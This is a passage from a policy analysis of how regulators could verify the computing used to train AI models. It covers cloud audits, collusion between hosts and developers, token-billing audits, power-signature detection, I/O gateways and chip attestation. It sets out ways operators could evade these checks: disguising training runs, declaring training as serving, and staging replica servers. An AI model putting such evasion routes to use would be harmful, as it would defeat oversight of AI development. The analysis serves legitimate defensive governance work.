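2. It calculates each customer's operations with the usual formula. If it has not measured utilisation, it uses a default rate or makes an estimate from power consumption.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the result against the total chip-hours billed.
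4. Twice a year, it reports the total for each customer, with supporting records, to the export control agency or an accredited auditor.

The host performs all four steps. The check in the third step would reveal a job that was billed but not logged, but the host produces both the bill and the logs. The procedure has no equivalent of the home network's gateway. The developer's job log could fill that role, and the auditor could check a sample of the reported totals against it.

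Avellar and Grunewald recognise that customers could spread work over several hosts, and say the audits would probably need an information-sharing platform among cloud companies. They compare it to the systems banks use to share signs of possible fraud, but do not describe in detail how it would work. They rate the audits as novel, meaning that nobody currently uses them for export controls or in other verification systems. They rate effectiveness as medium, which they define as meaningful assurance with "evasion paths accessible to a sophisticated actor". They also call the audits "relatively invasive". These ratings are their own judgements and do not come from tests.

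A medium rating seems fair if the platform exists, though several details could still make the total wrong. Without the platform, the audits would reveal little about a developer that spread its work across hosts.

To limit the burden, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter. If the minimum for reporting were one million, a developer could divide 7.2 million chip-hours among ten hosts, use 720,000 at each and never appear in a report. The minimum would have to apply to the combined total, so hosts would also have to send in the smaller amounts.

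Default utilisation rates cause another problem. If one of the three hosts in the earlier example measured 45% and the other two assumed 35%, their reports would add up to 9.8 × 10^24 operations. The developer would appear to be just below the EU threshold when it was 15% above it. Hosts should therefore report chip-hours by chip type alongside any estimate of operations, so that the verifier can apply the same method to every host's figures.

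Half-yearly totals can also split a run between two reports. If the 60-day run lasted from 1 June to 30 July, half of it would appear in each. With three hosts, the verifier would receive six numbers of about 1.9 × 10^24, each less than a fifth of the threshold. The run code in each host's records would let the verifier match these numbers and add them up. Hosts would also need a common rule for jobs that continue past the end of a period. T-Mobile Czech Republic assigns a billing transfer that covers a month end to a single invoice, which works if everyone does the same. If one host assigned a whole job to July and another divided its jobs at midnight, their July totals would not be comparable.

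Adding up the reports can also make the total too high. If a reseller rents chips from a host and sells a developer access to them, the host and the reseller may both report the same chip-hours. The verifier can avoid counting them twice if the record names the host separately from the company that sent the bill.

Each host could connect once to a compute clearing house, as a mobile network connects to a hub, instead of exchanging records directly with every other host. The clearing house could match customer codes, remove duplicates and tell the verifier when a developer's combined use passed a limit, without showing any host what its competitors had sold. Just as some mobile operators wanted separate suppliers for data and financial clearing, one organisation could collect the hosts' records and another the developers' declarations, so that a mistake or leak at one would not affect both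 sets of data.

A clearing house cannot add up records it never receives, so the developer should declare every host it used, and every host should declare its customers. If the developer left out a host that had reported it as a customer, the verifier would see the omission immediately. If the developer named a host that had sent no record, the verifier would know to ask that host, even if it had never reported before. The verifier would miss a host only if neither the host nor the developer declared the other. It would also miss any chips that the developer owned and did not declare.

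## When host and developer both gain from a false record

Comparing a host's record with a developer's log exposes a false figure only if at least one of them wants the figure to be correct. In roaming, one network usually does, because every extra megabyte on the bill moves money from the home network to the visited network. A compute declaration moves no money between host and developer, and both may benefit from a low figure.

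### Who objects to a false figure

*Trustworthy Local Breakout* proposes a second count on the traveller's phone to check the visited network's count under local breakout. The visited network wants a high number and the traveller wants a low one, so a figure that both confirm should be about right. This depends on the traveller caring about the number, and someone on a flat-rate plan with plenty of data left might confirm almost anything.

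The table applies the same reasoning to rented chips. A developer uses 9 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 each, and one record is wrong by 2 million chip-hours.

| False figure | Effect on host | Effect on developer | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill too high | Gains $4 million | Loses $4 million | Developer |
| Bill too low | Loses $4 million | Gains $4 million | Host |
| Declaration too high, bill correct | None | May face extra rules | Developer |
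| Declaration too low, bill correct | None | May avoid extra rules | Nobody |

If the chips are H100s at 35% utilisation, 9 million chip-hours come to about 1.12 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, while 7 million come to 8.7 × 10^24, which is below it. The developer therefore has a strong reason to want the false declaration in the last row, and the host has no financial reason to contradict it.

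### Opposed interests in AI bills

Companies that sell access to AI models by the token do have interests opposed to their customers', but the customers can't see how many tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much.

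This would be harder for a provider that had to disclose how likely each token was, because odd divisions would look suspicious. But the researchers wrote a program that finds plausible ways to divide the text into more tokens, and it earned more than it cost to run. They recommend charging by the character instead, which would remove the reason to split words. Customers could count the characters themselves, except in any reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. Chip-hours are better in this respect, because a developer can keep its own count.

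An auditor can also look for overcharging statistically. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that examines one reply at a time. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported number. The auditor keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every reply:

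new score = old score × (1 + weight × difference)

If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. An honest provider's differences average zero, so its score has no tendency to rise, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. A dishonest provider's score grows exponentially. With a weight of 0.07, which the researchers used for one Llama model, each reply with one extra token multiplies the score by about 1.07. Ignoring random variation, the score would pass 20 after 45 replies. With three extra tokens per reply, it would take 16 replies.

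The researchers tried the test on simulated providers running small models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They audited each honest provider 150 times with no false alarms, and caught the dishonest ones within about 70 replies. The auditor can use replies that customers saved before the provider knew about the audit, so a provider that stops cheating when the auditor arrives may still get caught. However, the auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, and nobody has yet tried the test on a commercial provider. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could inflate its token counts and still pass this test and two other recent audits, because all three rely on evidence that the provider controls.

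The test also detects only over-reporting. If a provider reported too few tokens, its score would fall towards zero and the auditor would never flag it. That is fine for customers, who don't need protection from bills that are too low, but a compute verifier worries mainly about under-reporting. The test would be easy to reverse mathematically, but honest data for it would be harder to get, because a host and developer that both wanted a low count could choose what to show the auditor.

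### What it costs to falsify the bill

The verifier can ask for the invoice as well as the declaration, so the two companies would have to falsify both. In the example, the host would bill for 7 million chip-hours instead of 9 million, and the invoice would fall from $18 million to $14 million. The developer would then pay the other $4 million separately, perhaps as a consulting fee.

To hide 2 million chip-hours, the developer therefore makes a side payment of $4 million to the host, which it would have owed anyway. The extra cost is whatever the host demands for the risk of getting caught, which depends on the penalties. The companies could also avoid a separate payment by raising the price of the remaining 7 million chip-hours to about $2.57 each.

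Many hosts would probably refuse to falsify records. A large host has a reputation to protect, and engineers and accountants at both companies might notice the false record. But the developer needs only one willing host, and it can choose where to rent.

Having both companies sign the records doesn't solve this. The best evidence comes from *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which built a billing protocol for a chain of three companies. The first runs software that makes requests on a customer's behalf, the second is a broker that picks a model provider, and the third is the provider. Whenever one company passes a request to the next, both sign a record of it and keep a copy. An auditor later checks that every accepted request appears on the bill exactly once.

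In the main test, attackers altered bills and records but gave them valid signatures. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler system that only checked each record's signature accepted the first false bill in all 100 rounds. The researchers then let some of the companies collude:

| Who colluded | False records accepted |
|---|---|
| Broker and provider | 0 of 500 |
| Requesting company and broker, to hide requests | 500 of 500 |
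| All three companies | 500 of 500 |

In the first case, the requesting company still had a signed record that contradicted the other two, but in the other cases the auditor had no such record. The results are all-or-nothing because they follow from the protocol's logic, so more trials would not change them. Du and colleagues promise only that an accepted bill agrees with the evidence the auditor receives.

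When a developer rents directly from a host, the two hold all the billing records, so their collusion resembles the case in the last row. An honest reseller between them would have its own record, which could expose the lie.

### Roaming fraud with several beneficiaries

Telecom companies have long dealt with fraud that profits more than one party. In international revenue share fraud, criminals generate calls to numbers that are expensive to call and take a share of the charges. Suppose a gang takes stolen Spanish SIM cards to Canada and calls such numbers for hours. The Canadian network records the calls and bills the Spanish network. Part of the money goes to the operator that controls the numbers, and that operator pays the gang. The Canadian network's records are accurate, even though the gang made the calls only to create charges.

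International revenue share fraud often involves a dishonest operator working with a premium-rate service provider (Sahin and Francillon, *Understanding and Detecting International Revenue Share Fraud*). Criminals exploit the trust between carriers and collect their money through a complicit one, according to *Toll fraud, international revenue share fraud and more* (Gibson, 2018), a report by the security company Trend Micro and Europol, the EU's police agency. Some carriers make this easier by rewarding sales staff for higher volumes but not for avoiding criminal customers. A host that pays its sales staff by the chip-hour could have the same problem.

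The industry's loss estimates are large but vary widely. Gibson cites an estimate of nearly $27 billion from the Communications Fraud Control Association (CFCA), an industry body. The CFCA's later surveys put losses at $38.95 billion in 2023 and $41.82 billion in 2025, according to the telecoms vendor TNS. CyberScoop's *Astronomical costs, geopolitical headaches* reports an estimate by Europol and Trend Micro of more than €29 billion a year, while GSMA cites €10.6 billion from a 2019 Europol report.

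The estimates vary partly because they include different things. The CFCA total reported by TNS covers fraudulent text messages and faked caller numbers, and the €29 billion covers everything from consumer scams to corporate fraud. None of the figures separates roaming from other telecom fraud, or collusion between companies from fraud by outsiders. They may be too low, since Gibson says many carriers don't report losses because they fear regulation. But Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

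The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019), a review of the EU roaming market, gives a narrower figure. In a March 2019 survey, 24% of operators said they had seen fraudulent use of SIM cards for calls or texts within the EU and its close partners. This shows that the problem is common, but not how much it costs.

Revenue share fraud also costs a party inside the billing system money. That party is the home network, so it has a reason to investigate, and the industry introduced four-hour reporting to help it investigate sooner. If a host and developer agree to hide computing, neither loses anything, so a verifier can't expect either to complain.

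Capacity Media reports that, according to Europol, patient fraudsters wait for carriers' logs to expire before they launder the money. A host should therefore be required to keep its raw meter readings long enough to cover a late investigation.

### True hours, false purpose

A developer could conceal training without hiding any chip-hours, by declaring 2 million hours of it as "serving" and paying the full $18 million. The chips, hours and invoice would all be correct, and no side payment would be needed. If only the developer attests to what the chips were used for, the host can say that it reported everything it knew.

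The closest parallel in roaming is the resale of SIM cards for permanent use in another country. The usage is real, but the customer is not a traveller. Fewer than 7% of the network operators that answered the European Commission's survey had seen such resale. Only nine of 91 included explicit measures against permanent roaming or similar misuse in their standard offers, although EU rules allowed them to.

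Operators that discovered businesses built on permanent roaming generally negotiated a commercial agreement with them instead of refusing access. Many also welcome permanent connections for machines because of the revenue. This is reasonable, since the limits on permanent roaming exist largely to protect the operators' own business. But it suggests that a company will not enforce a rule about how its service is used very strictly if the customer pays well and the company isn't harmed. A host would be in that position if a regulator asked it to question customers about training runs.

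The verifier should therefore apply any presumption about what the chips were used for itself. If large groups of linked chips count as training unless the developer shows otherwise, the host should only have to report how the chips were linked and for how long, and should have no power to grant exceptions.

### A host that owns part of its customer

Some hosts own shares in the developers that rent from them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These shares only slightly weaken the conflict over the bill. If a host with a 20% stake overcharges by $4 million, its shares lose about $800,000 in value, and the host still gains $3.2 million.

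Shares matter more for the declaration, because the host now benefits if the developer avoids regulation. Suppose the host leaves 2 million chip-hours off the bill and receives no side payment. It loses $4 million in revenue, but the developer becomes more valuable by the $4 million it saves plus V, the value of avoiding the rules. With a stake of s, the host gains overall if:

s × (V + $4 million) > $4 million

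V has to be more than $16 million for a 20% stake and more than $76 million for a 5% stake. These are small amounts for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, so even a short delay to a new model could plausibly cost a company of that size more than $16 million. The host might therefore falsify the record without receiving a bribe. Its interest in the bill no longer guarantees that it will object to a false record, though this doesn't mean that any of these companies would falsify one.

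Mobile operators that belong to the same group provide a rough comparison. The European Commission found that for most operators, average prices inside and outside the group were close, with some paying less inside the group and others paying more. Common ownership therefore doesn't necessarily distort prices, although this finding doesn't show whether the operators measured usage honestly. No operator in a group sent more than half of its roaming traffic to sister companies, so all of them also had outside partners who could question their bills. A host that rents most of its chips to one developer would have fewer such partners.

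Credits can remove the conflict over the bill. Suppose a host gives a developer $100 million in computing credits that expire in December, and the developer expects to use only $80 million. If the host overcounts by 2 million chip-hours, the developer loses $4 million in credits that it expected to lose anyway. It has little reason to complain, and the host may want to show that customers are using its chips. The host could also leave 2 million chip-hours off the account as a favour, and no cash would be missing. Compute records should therefore state all chip-hours, including any the host gives away, separately from the method of payment.

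### A developer that owns its data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips has no host to bill it. It runs the meter, keeps the job log and writes the declaration itself, so if the three agree, the verifier learns only that the developer has been consistent.

If each team inside the company has a budget for chips, a research team will object when it is charged for hours that the team serving customers used. Internal accounts can therefore help to find mistakes. But both teams answer to the same managers, who can order a false declaration without changing either team's budget.

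Outside companies have some records, such as the invoice for the chips. If it shows 20,000 H100s, the developer had at most 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 35% utilisation, that would be about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the EU threshold. Like a cloud bill, the invoice only sets an upper limit on the compute used. To learn more, the verifier would need physical or cryptographic evidence of what the chips were doing.

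### Would audited accounts and tax records help?

One response is to require the compute declaration to match the financial records that the companies already have to show auditors and tax authorities. Lying to the verifier would then require lying to them as well, which carries its own risks. Gibson recommends a similar check for telecom fraud, which investigators can trace by comparing financial records with call data.

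This would give both companies a reason to keep the $4 million on the books. Without it, the host would understate its revenue to investors, and a profitable developer would pay another $840,000 in US federal tax, at the 21% corporate rate. But they could record it as a consulting fee. The host would still report the revenue and the developer would still deduct the expense, so both totals would be correct even though the description was false.

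A financial auditor could easily miss this. Auditors look mainly for errors large enough to matter to investors, and $4 million is about 0.025% of Anthropic's half-year revenue. They also have no particular reason to check chip-hours, because their job is to check amounts of money.

The verifier could make better use of the accounts by asking for all payments between the two companies and their affiliates, however they are labeled on the invoices. Dividing the total by the lowest plausible price gives a maximum number of chip-hours. In the example, $18 million divided by $2 is 9 million, so the developer would have to show that it received $4 million worth of consulting. The verifier could detect the higher price of $2.57 with the same calculation. Developers do buy storage and support from hosts, so the verifier should treat the result as a reason to ask questions, not as a final count.

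| Way of lowering the declared total | Would the payments reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Pay for hidden hours as consulting | Yes, if the verifier counts all payments |
| Raise the price of the remaining hours | Yes, if the verifier knows the normal price |
| Accept free hours from a host that owns shares | No, because there is no payment |
| Use credits | Only if the host records them all |
| Call training "serving" | No, because the payment is correct |
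| Train in the developer's own data centre | No, because there is no host to pay |

Tax records may be more useful for finding undeclared chips than undeclared hours. At an assumed $30,000 each, 5,000 chips would cost $150 million, and deducting that cost would eventually save a profitable developer $31.5 million in US federal tax. A developer that hid the chips from the tax authority would give up that saving, though one with no taxable profit would have less to lose. If a developer claimed the deduction, the verifier could ask where the chips were.

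## Evidence that does not depend on the host or the developer

When a host and developer agree on a false record, or are the same company, the verifier needs its own measurement, like the one a home network gets from its gateway. Researchers have proposed several sources, including electricity meters and chips that sign records of the computations they run. Some have done well in tests, but only on single machines or in simulated data centres.

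*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two tasks. The first is to check that declarations are accurate, for example that a developer trained its model with the code and data it named. The second is to check that no work went undeclared, either on known chips or in an unreported data centre. Success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. For example, a verifier could repeat a declared training run, get exactly the same model, and still miss a second run on the chips next to it.

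### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is a way to look for undeclared work on known chips. The verifier measures a site's total computing and calculates how much of it the declared work explains. If little is left over, there was no room for a large hidden run. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of doing this, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews.

The simplest starts with active chip-hours. The verifier could count these with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, plus seals and cameras to expose tampering, so the total wouldn't come from the host's bill. It then assumes that the developer ran its code efficiently:

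chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed model utilisation)

Take the earlier example of 7.2 million H100-hours. The developer achieved 35% utilisation and honestly declares 9.0 × 10^24 operations, but the verifier assumes 50%:

7.2 million × 35 ÷ 50 = 5.04 million chip-hours explained

The other 2.16 million chip-hours, 30% of the total, look suspicious even though the developer hid nothing. A dishonest developer that reached 50% utilization could have used those hours for another 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and the verifier would see the same figures. If the verifier assumed 35% instead, it would clear both developers.

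Baker and colleagues would set the assumption high, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than the verifier expected. To limit false alarms, they would base it on what similar jobs have achieved, and perhaps help developers reach that level. The verifier could also time part of the declared work on its own chips. If the developer's code never got above 37%, the unexplained share in the example would fall from 30% to about 5%. But a developer could hand over deliberately slow code, so the verifier would have to check it for unnecessary steps.

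### What a power meter can rule out

Another method estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

operations explained = declared operations × assumed ratio of hardware to model operations

The ratio accounts for recomputation. It is normally 1 in serving, because the chips don't repeat work. With full recomputation, the example's 9.0 × 10^24 declared operations become 1.2 × 10^25, so a verifier that assumed a ratio of 1 would be unable to explain a quarter of the total. Assuming 1.33 would remove the gap, but a developer that did not recompute could then use the allowance for hidden work.

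Operations per unit of energy are even harder to determine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured them on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold across number formats and data values, and twofold within 16-bit arithmetic alone. It also depends on the chip's clock speed, which the researchers had no permission to control. A power meter doesn't measure number format, data values or clock speed, so an operator could use less energy for the declared work than the verifier has to allow for, and use the difference for hidden work.

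The researchers calculated the largest amount of hidden work that could go unnoticed, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Each row of the table adds a condition to those in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
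| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a tested type of model calculation | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a smaller number format, which runs faster. This limit is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and cheating schedules that used the same amount of energy, and the cheating ones hid work equivalent to up to 41% of the chip's capacity. If H100s behaved like A100s, hidden work in the example could reach 41% of capacity, or about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to cross the EU threshold unnoticed.

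The lower figures will be difficult to achieve. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed, and no method for establishing it independently is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at roughly 100%. The researchers also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter. A separate meter would also pick up power losses and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty.

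The cost of metering depends on where the meters go. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data centre, whereas precise readings for each chip could require redesigned servers and thousands of sensors.

### Telling training from serving

The pattern of power use over time carries information that the total does not. The third method of compute accounting uses this pattern, or signature:

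chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches the declared work

A classifier is a looser version of the same idea that labels work as training, serving or something else without requiring details of the particular job. Either tool could expose a developer that declared training as serving.

The cheapest sensors to use are those already inside the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect hidden training from nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second without slowing the work. A host could use it to check a customer, who normally has no control over the host's monitoring. The readings are much less useful for checking the host, because the host could alter them or replay old ones. The verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect them.

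An auditor could measure a chip's power use with its own sensor instead of relying on the host or the developer for evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. Training stood out mainly by a brief dip in power during the step that updates the model's parameters. The auditor would need access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

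In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to match signatures. He recorded an H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, then flagged anything that looked different. This method doesn't require examples of training or guesses about how an operator might disguise it.

One power meter at the entrance to a data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in a simulation whether such a meter could detect training. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that serving a model to users does not produce.

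| Study | Who controls the sensor | Tested on | Main result | Training caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Host | Nine types of chip | 98.2% of work labelled correctly | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Verifier | One H200 | 97% labelled correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Verifier | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training caught | At least 99.9% |
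| Kimpson and colleagues | Verifier | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

These results are promising, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. Kimpson's operator, for example, did not adjust its disguises to beat his detector. Both H200 studies also used hardware hosted by the same company, so they provide little evidence of how well a probe would work elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence, with 1,404 runs on machines of up to eight chips.

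Even imperfect detection could make hiding a training run expensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. In the simulation, the only disguise that worked required 93–267% more computing to train a small model to the same standard. If the same increase applied to the run of 7.2 million chip-hours, the developer would need another 6.7 to 19.2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, hiding the run would cost about $13 million to $38 million.

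False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a site with 5,000 chips would produce about 13,600 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a verifier clearly couldn't investigate each chip separately. It could instead look for simultaneous alarms on hundreds of chips, which a large training run should trigger.

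The signature method also depends on recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which made the monitor useless, but the fault was obvious. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Running a known training job, much like a reference job for a billing meter, exposed some faulty monitors but not all.

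None of these tests shows which training run a chip is working on, so they are most useful for chips that the host lists as idle or serving, and less useful at a site where training is already declared. They may also work less well on synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, which can look like serving.

### Recording what enters and leaves

The closest counterpart to the home network's gateway is a network tap, a device that copies or records the data on a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting one on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

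1. The gateway calculates a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. A separate secure facility repeats the work to confirm that the declared model turns those inputs into those outputs.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

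In roaming, each network relies on its own meter. The gateway preserves this arrangement by using passive glass splitters to give the operator and the verifier copies of the same light signals from the cables. The operator can then confirm that the verifier receives only fingerprints, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them. Neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

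Cankaya and colleagues estimate, pessimistically in their view, that storing a year of data from a site with 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The gateway is still only a design, but they expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway's parts, such as optical splitters and fast hashing hardware, are already in commercial use.

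Unlike a roaming gateway, this one would not measure the quantity in dispute, which is the number of operations, because a data centre can do a great deal of computing while sending out very little traffic. The design is instead meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building. An operator could still conceal some information in a model's ordinary answers, because re-running the model doesn't always reproduce them exactly. Someone could also carry the results out on a disk, so the site would need physical monitoring too.

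Taps on the cables between chips would give more direct evidence. Baker and colleagues say some versions could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment. Researchers still have to work out how to use the intercepted data to confirm that the chips did only the declared work.

### Repeating part of the work

Fingerprints show that the operator has not changed its data, but the verifier must still check whether the declared computation produced the declared result. It can do this by repeating a random sample of the computation. For a training run, it could start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training up to the point where the next copy was saved, and compare the result with that copy.

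As with hidden reference jobs, a random sample of 29 records has a 95% chance of including at least one false record if a tenth of all records are false. Repeating 29 separate hours of the 60-day run on 5,000 chips would take 145,000 chip-hours, or 2% of the original run, and would cost $290,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A verifier with only 500 chips would need about 12 days, if the work could run on fewer chips and still give a comparable result.

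Even when a declaration is honest, repeating the work may not reproduce the results exactly, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently and some of the variation is random. Baker and colleagues think that verifiers could either remove this variation or allow for it statistically. In some training experiments, it was small compared with the signs of cheating. A harder problem is code or data designed to pass the test without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues list several defences, such as requiring code to follow the normal structure of training, but say that reliable checks still need more research.

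The developer would also be handing over its most valuable secrets, so the check would have to run on a cluster that both sides had inspected and guarded, and the verifier would receive only the result. The cluster would not need a new kind of chip, but the two sides would have to agree on its hardware, software and physical security.

A verifier can re-run declared work to confirm the number of operations, which compute accounting requires. Re-running alone can't detect undeclared work, because the verifier can repeat only what the developer has shown it.

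### Chips that sign their own statements

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about the software it is running, could in principle cover both declared and undeclared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The enclosure would erase the secret signing key if someone tried to open it.

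These processors could combine their records across a whole cluster. The verifier might then receive a signed statement that a run used fewer than 10^25 operations, without learning the exact total or anything about the model. With a good enough count, the verifier would no longer have to guess the utilisation, but it would still have to decide which operations belong in the total.

Unlike the gateway, this design requires every party to trust the same device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the full design and monitoring the supply chain for the processors and enclosures. Cankaya and colleagues are more doubtful that this would be enough. They cite a survey that concluded that no single method of checking a chip gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. This objection is serious if the verifier and the chip's manufacturer are in rival countries.

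Some components of the system exist, but the full system does not, so there are no figures for its accuracy or cost. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's chips offered some encryption and attestation, but not for jobs that ran across several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, though early ones might be less secure or support only simple rules. Data centres might have to replace older chips that are too insecure to attest to anything reliably.

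Checking a chip's location is much closer to ready. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. An operator may still be able to distort the delays, and the method works only once a chip is installed and connected. Location checks could help a verifier keep a registry of sites accurate, but they do not show what the chips are computing.

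### Token bills tied to the computation

Developers that sell models through a host could check the token count with the billing protocol that Du and colleagues published in November 2026. The protocol collects signatures and also links each charge to a particular computation, in a record that connects the input, the registered model, the number of tokens and the price. This prevents a provider from taking a genuine token count from one request and attaching it to another.

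The provider can support this record by having protected hardware attest to the computation or by supplying a cryptographic proof, which an auditor can check without seeing the private data. Generating proofs is slow, so the provider can commit to the evidence before the bill is settled and produce the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight requests, this cut the protocol's immediate processing time from 1.20 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds.

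In the main speed test, which covered five models, throughput was 94.4–107.4% of normal, and the protocol took 54–66 milliseconds to process each request. These figures are for a version in which only the provider signs the receipts, and they exclude the overhead of full proofs. Such receipts still depend on the provider's honesty about what it measured.

The protocol is a working prototype that could eventually give a developer a much better way to check its share of the revenue. It is less useful for verifying total compute, because a hidden training run involves no customer request and so would never appear in the billing evidence.

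### Inspections and staged servers

All these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. The most direct way to check is to visit the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure for American export controls in which the company first sends its inventory, rack layout and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, photograph the equipment and report any differences. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective and already established, but invasive, labour-intensive and costly.

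In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved setting up non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. A simple check of serial numbers would miss the alleged deception.

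Inspectors should therefore confirm the identity of the people they meet, look for altered labels and check that the equipment works. A chip that signs a reply with its own key is better evidence than a label. For compute accounting, inspectors could also run a reference job across a random group of servers, since a replica server can't do the calculations.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing video in real time. Inspectors can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. They could also require the owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. This should cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056.

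Inspectors can confirm that 5,000 chips are present, but not how they were used last month. They can also miss sites that nobody declared. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country.

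### Employees as witnesses

Even if neither company objects to a false declaration, someone who works for them might. Large AI projects often involve hundreds of people. Engineers may notice that a declared run doesn't match the one they worked on, and construction workers or electricity suppliers may know about an unreported data centre.

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office controlled by the verifier. If every visit lasted the same time, managers couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards could also encourage staff to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with individual rewards set at 10–30% of the resulting fines.

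A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so it could start long before tamper-proof chips are available. Its accuracy is hard to estimate, because a small, loyal group might keep a secret for years, and a company can divide up the work so that few people understand all of it. But an employee may be the only source for a site that is missing from both the host's and the developer's records.

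## When the host competes with its customer

A verifier can compare a host's record with a developer's log only if the developer is willing to share details of its training runs. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because several of the largest hosts also build AI models and could use those details to compete with them. Most roaming partners serve different countries, so they don't have this problem. For partners that do compete, European regulators have written rules to protect networks that depend on a rival, and parts of these rules would work for cloud hosts.

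### What a rival could learn

A rival could learn a lot from the daily record for 5,000 chips described earlier. A job that occupies 4,000 chips for weeks is probably the developer's main training run, and when it ends, a new model may be a few months away. The rival could also roughly estimate the run's size from its chip-hours. Assuming utilisation of 20–60%, 7.2 million H100-hours amounts to between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.54 × 10^25 operations. Frequent restarts suggest technical trouble, and an abandoned run suggests that an idea failed.

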